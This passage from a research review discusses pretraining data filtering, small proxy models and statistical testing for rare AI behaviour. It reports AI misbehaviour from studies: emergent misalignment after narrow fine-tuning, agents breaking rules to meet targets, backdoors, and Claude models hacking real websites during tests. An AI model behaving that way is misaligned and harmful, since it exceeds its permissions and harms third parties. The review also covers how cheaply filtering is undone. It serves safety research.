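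The trend could reverse in much larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. They also found that when they deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

### The same test on proteins

Protein language models process proteins much as language models process text, with amino acids as the tokens. They learn to fill in hidden amino acids. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the training data.

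Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and this effect again grew with model size. Their loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008. The team also tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose equally with and without filtering.

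A small part of the data accounted for most of the effect. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about one database entry in 900, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 in models with 650 million parameters. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 42 times as many entries, raised it by 0.161. The narrower filters harmed predictions mostly for the virus families they removed. Knowledge of one family therefore seems fairly separate from knowledge of another, as the first premise of the tail argument requires.

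However, one virus family accounted for over three quarters of the damage in the largest model, and this was also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. A filter can only take away what a model would otherwise have learned, so removing text about something models never master has little effect. Each model had only one training run, so the study can't show how much the results depend on chance.

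Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long training runs in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would cost about $50, so filtering is cheap to reverse for anyone who already has the right data. Suitable text about weapons may be harder to obtain than protein sequences, most of which are public. The question set and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used were fairly harmless, but creating them, along with material on other subjects, had cost more than $200,000.

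### Where filtering works less well

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It has been less successful with simple tendencies, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between broad areas of knowledge and narrower behaviours.

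O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to how precise the knowledge has to be. A fact about a particular virus comes from a small number of documents, and a model not trained on them can only guess. A model needs no special information to be rude or to try to help a criminal. It can do either by combining ordinary words in a new way, so the behaviour doesn't depend on any small set of documents.

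Casper and colleagues also report that filtering has not worked well for niche topics in science. This is a problem for the tail argument, which might lead one to expect the rarest knowledge to be the easiest to remove. One possible reason is that a model trained without a niche topic has still learned the surrounding field, so it has most of the prerequisites and needs very little text to learn the topic. If so, the rarity of the knowledge offers little protection once someone can train the model further.

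According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering had been ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell whether such a failure comes from a poor filter or from a capability that doesn't depend on the removed text.

### Can a model refuse what it has never read about?

Removing dangerous text from its training data could also make a model less safe, because a model that knows nothing about a danger might not recognise a request that involves it. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of offensive language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that models trained without toxic passages wrote fewer of them but were also worse at identifying them.

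Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained billion-parameter models on cleaned web pages mixed with posts from 4chan, a web forum known for abuse, which made up as much as a quarter of the text. With more 4chan posts in the training text, probes could more easily detect toxic passages from a model's internal activity. The team then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting that activity as the models generated text. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one of their two tests.

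| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean web pages | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was initially more toxic but much easier to correct. Raising the share of 4chan posts above 10 percent of the training data made the steered model more toxic again. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan, while weak steering made them only slightly worse. Conventional training on preferred and rejected answers also worked better on models trained on some toxic text.

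Li and colleagues also ran automated attacks to get harmful answers from the models. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 prompts for the model trained partly on 4chan, and on 46 percent for the model trained only on clean text. That 15-prompt difference could easily be chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded on 80 percent or more of the prompts for both models, so training on toxic text did not by itself make the model refuse.

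Rathi and Radford found the reverse for medicine. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model that received those tokens as input but was not trained to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

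These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. To refuse all medical questions, a model only needs to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic posts mostly consist of familiar words, so a model has to distinguish between ways of using them. Rathi and Radford offer this explanation and tested it by checking whether probes could tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The filtered models did worse at this than the unfiltered one, but about as well at telling medical text from other text.

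A developer who wants a model to refuse everything about a subject can therefore filter that subject out of the training data and teach the refusal afterwards. But a hospital may need a model that explains how an infection spreads and still declines to help someone spread it. A filtered model would probably be worse at making that distinction. This matters less if the model has no dangerous knowledge to reveal, but a model that can look up the answer might pass on dangerous information without identifying it as dangerous.

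### Cyber capability and ordinary programming

Filtering training data is much less promising for limiting hacking ability. A defender looking for weaknesses in a program does much the same work as an attacker, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering could limit one without the other. Removing every document about security would still leave code, which a model has to understand to find faults.

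The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023. In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks if testers told it to and gave it access.

AISI measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete on its own, judged by how long a human expert would need. As Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains, the main figure requires 80 percent reliability and allows the model 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and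 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The study's best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

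The source of the skill is less clear. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's cyber skills grew out of training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes this. It hypothesizes, without inside knowledge of the training, that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on cyberattacks, and argues that such tasks are almost ideal for that method.

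Neither account supports the idea that models acquire this capability late because it is rare in web text. If it is a by-product, it resembles the composite tasks that models learn from their common parts. If Anthropic trained it directly, it was common in that training, as refusal is in safety training. A particular attack might still require an obscure fact, such as how an old piece of industrial equipment handles messages, and models could learn that fact late because it is rare.

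The capability also appears reliably across developers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, which sceptics cite as a reason not to treat Mythos as exceptional. AISI found that a leading model with openly available parameters trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If chance in a single training run decided whether a model could hack, the pattern would probably be less regular.

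The most difficult tasks do show some of the unreliability that the fourth premise predicts. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack end to end. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

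But this patchiness may not last. In AISI's November estimate, the length of task that models could complete with 80 percent reliability doubled as quickly as the length they could complete with 50 percent reliability. Models were therefore becoming dependable on longer tasks at the same pace as they became able to do them at all, but with a delay. Models can also fail at any of the many steps in a long task, so their failures on long tasks are weak evidence of how rare the underlying skills are.

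### Novices in a laboratory

Practical know-how is the hardest to test, because the test has to measure what a person can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and had them work alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials.

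Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so refusals by those classifiers can't explain the results. The participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

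The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without them (6.6 percent), and the difference was not significant (p = 0.76). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 percent of those without.

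This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially, but they probably did not make success ten times as likely.

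The models seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the final one of assembling DNA. This analysis was also done after the fact, but it fits the records of what participants asked the models. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To assemble DNA, they needed the model to analyse sequences and choose exact materials, and it often got these wrong. The group with models ordered its first materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones.

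Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests but helped novices less than those scores suggested, partly because experts write the test questions. An expert's question already contains the right technical terms and details, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask. Beginners also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model gets 90 percent of single questions right and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 steps of a procedure right only 12 percent of the time. Someone with experience can catch the mistakes, but a novice may lose a week to one of them.

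Written tests also don't measure manual and visual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to handle a dish without contaminating it. Know-how that is rare in text can therefore be fairly easy to find elsewhere. More than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded at growing cells, even though this relies on know-how that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

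Some participants may have used the models badly. All had four hours of general training in using models, but 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access became less confident in the models, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

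Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that current models could do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone acting alone would first have to set up, but they had no expert help and used models from mid-2025. Newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. That would remove one obstacle in the DNA task, though a person would still have to do the work correctly by hand.

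## Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Many of the experiments on refusal, honesty and dangerous knowledge used models with a few billion parameters or fewer, because training a leading model repeatedly on different text would be too expensive. Developers have the same problem when they plan a large model, so they often train a small model, called a proxy model, on each candidate collection of text to predict how a larger model would behave. They then train the large model on the collection that worked best.

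Researchers use small models as proxies for large ones to rank training data, to predict scores and to study how a behaviour works. Ranking data only requires the small and large models to agree on which of two collections is better. Predicting a score requires the results at small sizes to follow a trend that continues at larger sizes. Studying a mechanism requires the small model to produce the behaviour in the same way as the large one. A proxy can work well for one of these purposes and fail at the others. For example, the refusal rate might follow a trend across sizes even if refusals depend on alarming words in small models and on the meaning of the request in large ones.

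### Ranking training data

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained models of several sizes on ten collections of text and measured their loss on six kinds of test text. The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy generally rose and fell with those of a 760-million-parameter model. The proxy had 13 times fewer parameters and was trained on proportionally less text, so it used 175 times less computation.

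Results from proxies with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less computation, still agreed well with the large model's results on four of the tests. They agreed less well on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A lack of rare knowledge could explain the result on TriviaQA, but it is a weaker explanation for SQuAD because the passage contains the answer.

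Other studies find that proxies rank collections fairly well. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections. Comparing 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. *Olmix* (2026) compared proxies with billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures of sources. The rank correlation was about 0.89 or higher for proxies with at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 for those with one million.

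Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers train the proxies. To make a fair comparison, they usually train on every collection with the same settings, including the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. But developers of a large model adjust its settings to suit the text they have chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a collection of web pages and on a version with more repetition removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version produced the better model.

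Their explanation starts from what a single training step does to the loss on test text:

change in loss ≈ −η × a + η² × b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the update from the training text matches the update that would help on the test text, and b depends on the curvature of the loss. If η is very small, the second term hardly matters, so the ranking depends almost entirely on a. At ordinary learning rates, b can outweigh a difference in a and reverse the ranking.

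The remedy is to train proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Across 23 collections, this raised the rank correlation between the proxies and a larger model, which was tuned separately for each collection, from below 0.75 to above 0.92. The largest models in the study had only a billion parameters. The lower rate makes a proxy a better measure of how closely the training text resembles the test text, but it can't give the proxy a rare skill, because the proxy learns even less from each example.

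### A skill the proxy never learns

If a skill helps on one token in ten million and a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn it, the model has to train on ten billion tokens. A proxy trained on one billion tokens gets only 100 exposures, and if skills are all-or-nothing, it does not learn the skill at all.

Suppose a developer is choosing between collection A, which uses the skill this often, and collection B, which uses it a tenth as often.

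| Training run | Exposures from A | Exposures from B | Who learns the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 1 billion tokens | 100 | 10 | Neither |
| Large model, 30 billion tokens | 3,000 | 300 | Only the model trained on A |
| Proxy, with the skill 20 times as common in both | 2,000 | 200 | Only the model trained on A |

The ordinary proxy ranks the two collections as equal. If the extra material in A replaced more widely useful text, the proxy would rank B higher, and the developer would train the large model on the wrong collection even though the proxy had worked as intended.

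Making the skill more common, as in the last row, gives the proxy enough exposures, but the proxy may still lack capacity. Suppose the large model has 1.5 billion parameters, the proxy has 50 million, and the large model has just enough capacity for a skill used on one token in ten million. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, a model ten times smaller could learn facts only if they were about 14 times as common. At that rate, a model 30 times smaller would need the skill to be about 50 times as common, or one token in 200,000, so a twentyfold increase would not be enough.

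For this reason, Gu and colleagues warned that the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* that searching harder for a mixture that suited a 70-million-parameter model did not steadily improve the results for a 12-billion-parameter model.

The order of training transferred better. Choi and colleagues trained the small model on five kinds of reading puzzle, always giving it more of whichever kind was furthest behind. When the 12-billion-parameter model followed the same sequence after a short test of its own progress, it reached all its targets with 31 percent fewer tokens on average than with equal training on each kind. This fits the finding that different models learn skills in a similar order. But the small model could learn all five kinds of puzzle,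 so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a skill the small model can't learn.

The worked example may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that 100 exposures have no detectable effect. Khaddaj and colleagues found that proxies' losses could closely track those of the large model even on tests where the proxies did no better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues found the same for programming. Their small models hardly ever wrote a correct program, so accuracy gave almost no information about which collection was better. When the team instead measured the probability that the models gave to a correct program, it picked the better collection about 80 percent of the time.

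On two mathematics tests, the probabilities of correct answers predicted the larger model's accuracy little better than chance. A proxy is therefore more likely to detect a rare skill if the skill develops gradually and the researcher has a test for it.

### What agreement on average leaves out

If a small and a large model agree on average loss, that is almost no evidence that they will agree on rare behaviour, because a rare skill barely changes the average. The two models could rank all the collections in the same order by average loss but in different orders on every rare skill.

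Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured how much an average can hide. Instead of following one loss as models grow, a relative scaling law follows the ratio between the losses on two kinds of text:

ratio = γ × C^(β₁ − β₂)

where C is the computation used in training, γ sets the starting gap, β₁ is the rate of improvement on the reference text and β₂ is the rate on the other text. If β₂ is smaller than β₁, the second kind of text falls further behind as models grow, even though the loss on both is falling.

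The team trained 255 models on three collections of text and tested them on written English from different countries. With each tenfold increase in computation, the models' performance on Canadian English moved slightly closer to their performance on American English, while their performance on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell a further 0.3 to 0.9 percent behind. The smallest models trained on one of the collections did about equally well on Nigerian and Singaporean English, so testing only those models would have missed the difference that appeared with more computation. With 100 times as much, the models were about 2 percent worse on Singaporean English than on American English, and 5 percent worse on Nigerian English.

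English varieties with more speakers online improved faster (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties), as one would expect if models learn less common patterns later. The gaps between varieties hardly changed when Held and colleagues trained a small model of fixed size on more text, but they did change when the models grew and the amount of text stayed fixed. The less common varieties therefore seem to depend more on model size than on longer training.

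Academic subjects showed the opposite trend. The smallest models in one collection were 29 percent worse on the humanities than on science and mathematics, but the gap shrank to 5 percent or less at the largest scale. A developer therefore can't tell from a small model's poor results on a neglected subject whether the large model will also do badly.

Held and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to statements expressing risky attitudes. As computation grew, models gave more probability to statements endorsing self-improvement, gaining influence and self-copying. The probability of statements endorsing scheming or resisting correction did not rise noticeably, and in some collections it fell. A single average for "AI risk" would have hidden this difference. The models had no post-training, and giving a statement high probability is very different from acting on it.

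Even these comparisons concern behaviour that small models show often enough to measure. Nigerian English is uncommon in web text, but the researchers had hundreds of documents to test on. Nobody can fit a relative scaling law to a behaviour that never appears in the smaller models.

### Predicting a score

Predicting a score is harder than ranking two collections. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how scores on particular tasks change as the loss falls. The scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

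The loss itself is more predictable, but small models need extensive tuning to predict it well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a scaling law in models with as few as 4 million parameters. They estimated it accurately only after trying 256 combinations of training settings at each size, and could not estimate it reliably with 16. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8 percent of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Poor tuning can therefore make small models appear to behave differently from large ones. Even with good tuning, small errors grow when researchers extend the curve to much larger models.

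Lourie, Cho and colleagues infer abilities from loss, relying on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities when trained on the same text. They set aside questions about which text to use, which probably need other techniques. That is a serious limitation for safety research, where researchers often want to know what happens when the text changes. Two models could have the same average loss even if one had trained on thousands of papers about dangerous viruses and the other on text about gardening.

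*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from social science to describe the general problem with proxy experiments. Such an experiment can have good internal validity, meaning that it correctly identifies what caused a difference between the small models. Its weak point is external validity, which is whether the same cause has the same effect in the large model. More experiments on small models can't settle this, so researchers have to test larger ones.

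### Studying how a behaviour works

Researchers who study how models work internally look for circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tried to predict the circuits of larger models from those of smaller, related models, with partial success across six tasks. The best results came from using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the circuits of a 3-billion-parameter one, and the predictions got worse as the gap in size grew.

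A small model with the same design as a large one may be a better stand-in for it than a bigger model with a different design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found that a model's design predicted the layout of its circuits better than its size did. The circuits for three tasks were concentrated in one or two attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in models with one common design, but were spread over tens or hundreds of heads in models with another.

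*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that AI companies should publish small relatives of their private models, because safety methods found in the small models carry over to the large ones. Its best evidence comes from Oozeer and colleagues, who steered models by shifting their internal activity. They found useful shifts in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for much larger models. On seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, the translated shifts usually performed within 5 to 10 percent of shifts found in the large model itself. This is encouraging for behaviours that both models have, but the method offers no way to find a mechanism that exists only in the larger one.

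### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of whether small models can stand in for large ones, because researchers have looked for it in models of many sizes. In the original experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence to someone who wanted quick cash.

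In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that the effect was stronger in larger models. GPT-4.1 misbehaved more than its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4o-mini hardly misbehaved at all. They suggest that a model has to infer a malicious intention behind the insecure code and then apply it elsewhere, which they would not expect a weak model to do. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o-mini would probably have concluded that there was no effect.

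Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, to subtract the general effects of fine-tuning. Only two models, the post-trained ones with 235 and 671 billion parameters, misbehaved significantly more after insecure code with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, and it rose to 0.90 when the team used medical data instead of code.

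But small models can show the effect with suitable training data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. Their scale runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result).

| Model | Parameters | Average increase in misbehaviour |
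|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |

The increase had no clear relation to model size. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase, so the prompts alone don't explain the result. Ministral lost nearly seven points of general ability, which may account for part of its high score. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may come from its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method left many of its components unchanged.

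These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they appear to. Training on insecure code had a weak effect in this study too. The models trained on it gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original experiment, although they became more discriminatory on other tests. None of the eight models was as large as the two in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. The results still conflict for other kinds of data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment with medical data in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model misbehaved about 42 percent of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version at most 9 percent. Domingues and colleagues found slightly more misbehaviour in the smaller one. The two studies used different data and tests, and Domingues and colleagues ran each combination with only one random seed.

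The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This cut misbehaviour by about half on average in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

Different datasets can also change the same model's internal activity in different ways. In one model, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice shifted the activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more. So a mechanism found with one dataset may not apply to another dataset in the same model, let alone to a larger model.

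Rarity doesn't easily explain why fine-tuning on insecure code affects larger models more, because every model compared saw the same examples equally often. If Betley and colleagues are right, small models lack the ability to work out why somebody would write such code, which would make it a hard skill rather than a rare one. Repeating the same examples might not produce the effect in a small model, but examples with a more obvious intention, such as plainly harmful advice, could.

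### Trends that change with size

Even a clear trend across small models may not continue in larger ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring the effort needed to bring a fault below a fixed level and fitting it to a power law, effort = a × N^α, where N is model size. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If the effort grows at different rates for different faults, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates the total, so a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the growth in large ones.

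For example, suppose the total effort is 10 × n^0.5 + n^1.2, where n is a model's size relative to the smallest model. Between sizes 1 and 10, the effort grows about fourfold, with an apparent exponent of 0.63. Between sizes 100 and 1,000, it grows about twelvefold, with an exponent of 1.09. Someone who tested only the small models might conclude that the effort needed for safety grows more slowly than model size, when in the large models it grows faster.

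Canale measured the computation needed to correct Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For false answers, it hardly changed with size (α = −0.05). For risky attitudes, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much computation. Both trends became steeper towards the largest models, as the argument about mixtures would predict. For sycophancy, the estimate of α was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether α is below 1. These figures come from one family of models, a low-compute form of fine-tuning and questions with only two possible answers.

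Larger models sometimes behave better than smaller ones and sometimes worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave agents performance targets that they could meet by breaking rules. When it compared smaller and larger models from two families, sometimes only the larger model broke the rules and sometimes only the smaller one did. Greater ability helped some models find the forbidden shortcut and helped others realise that it was forbidden. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models behaved less harmfully in a simulated therapy setting but more harmfully in other settings.

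### Choosing a model for a safety question

A small model can show that a behaviour doesn't require a large one. Kim and Kim's 2-billion-parameter model learned to refuse blatant requests from 256 examples, and no experiment on a larger model could overturn that. Small models are also suitable for comparing ways to change a behaviour they already have, such as two methods of reducing wrongful refusals, though a developer would still have to confirm the better one on at least one larger model. They also make it practical to repeat an experiment with many random seeds, which matters when chance decides whether a run acquires a skill.

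Before a small model can stand in for a large one on a rare fact or a response to a rare situation, researchers have to make examples of it common in the small model's training data. Canale did this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. When the trainer knew the trigger, further training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. Safety training without that knowledge failed at four of the five model sizes. This comparison required models that had learned the backdoor, and a small model might not have learned it from seeing the trigger twice in a billion tokens.

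This kind of experiment can show how a behaviour responds to treatment, but not how often it would arise by itself. Teaching a model the behaviour artificially may also change how the model stores it. König and colleagues cite privacy research, where experimenters often fine-tune a model repeatedly on private data to measure how much it reveals. In pretraining, a model usually trains on a document once and soon forgets it, so these experiments tend to overestimate how much private data would leak. To reduce such errors, researchers can vary the frequency of the examples and the size of the model, as Gu and colleagues did with biographies, and check whether larger models need fewer examples.

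Researchers need large models to study behaviour that depends on an ability small models lack, such as recognising a dangerous procedure that someone has split into innocent-looking steps. They also need large models to estimate how often a deployed model will misbehave, or to support any claim that it won't. A billion-parameter model that can't complete a week-long programming project will never covertly sabotage one, so the absence of sabotage is no evidence about how a model that can complete the project would behave.

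## How to test for behaviour that is rare

A model can behave well in every test its developer runs and still do something harmful once in a million answers. Whether the developer could have found that failure in advance depends on what is rare about it. The training data may contain few tokens that call for a skill, a finished model may occasionally fail at a request it usually handles well, or users may hardly ever put the model in a particular situation.

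None of these implies either of the others:

| Example | Skill in the training data | Failure when the situation comes up | Situation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year a small-town museum opened | Rare | Almost every time | Rare |
| A tax form introduced last month | Rare | Almost every time | Common |
| A plain request for help with a bomb | Common in safety training | Rare | Fairly common |
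| The same request in Morse code | Common in English, rare in Morse | Every time | Very rare |

A model's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in different situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Very different models can therefore have the same overall rate. Suppose one model fails on one answer in a million, whatever the question, while another fails on every request in Morse code and on nothing else. If one request in a million is in Morse code, the two models have the same failure rate, but testing with more ordinary questions would eventually expose only the first.

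### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
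|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail a million times in a billion uses. That doesn't mean so many failures are likely, because the true rate may be far lower.

Tests of ordinary size can easily miss rare behaviour, as a recent case shows. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, notes that Claude models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs. The models hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic noticed only when it later reviewed its records. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer who did 3,000 runs would have had a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one.

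The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a developer asks 300 questions ten times each and sees no failures. If failures cluster in certain questions, as lies did on MASK, the repeats add little, and the developer has learned only that fewer than one question in 100 causes failures. That is ten times weaker than the bound for 3,000 separate questions.

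### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Recording only whether each answer passed wastes information. A query that would draw a harmful answer once in a thousand tries is much more worrying than one that would do so once in a billion, although a single try will probably show nothing in either case. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures from tests in which none occurred. Their method has five steps:

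1. Take a sample of test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. For a deployment with n queries, find the score that only one query in n should exceed, which is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
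5. Convert that score back into a probability, p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The form of the score comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the upper tail approaches one of a few standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the relation in step 3 is a straight line, so −log p shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of queries grows by a fixed factor.

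Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test query in 90 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and that the highest probability among 900 queries is 0.001. Then a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.3, and the line continues as follows.

| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 900 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 9,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 90,000 | 3.89 | 2% |

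A developer who asked each of the 900 queries once would have at least a 90 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer. But the forecast is that the model would give a harmful answer to the worst of 90,000 queries about once in 50 tries.

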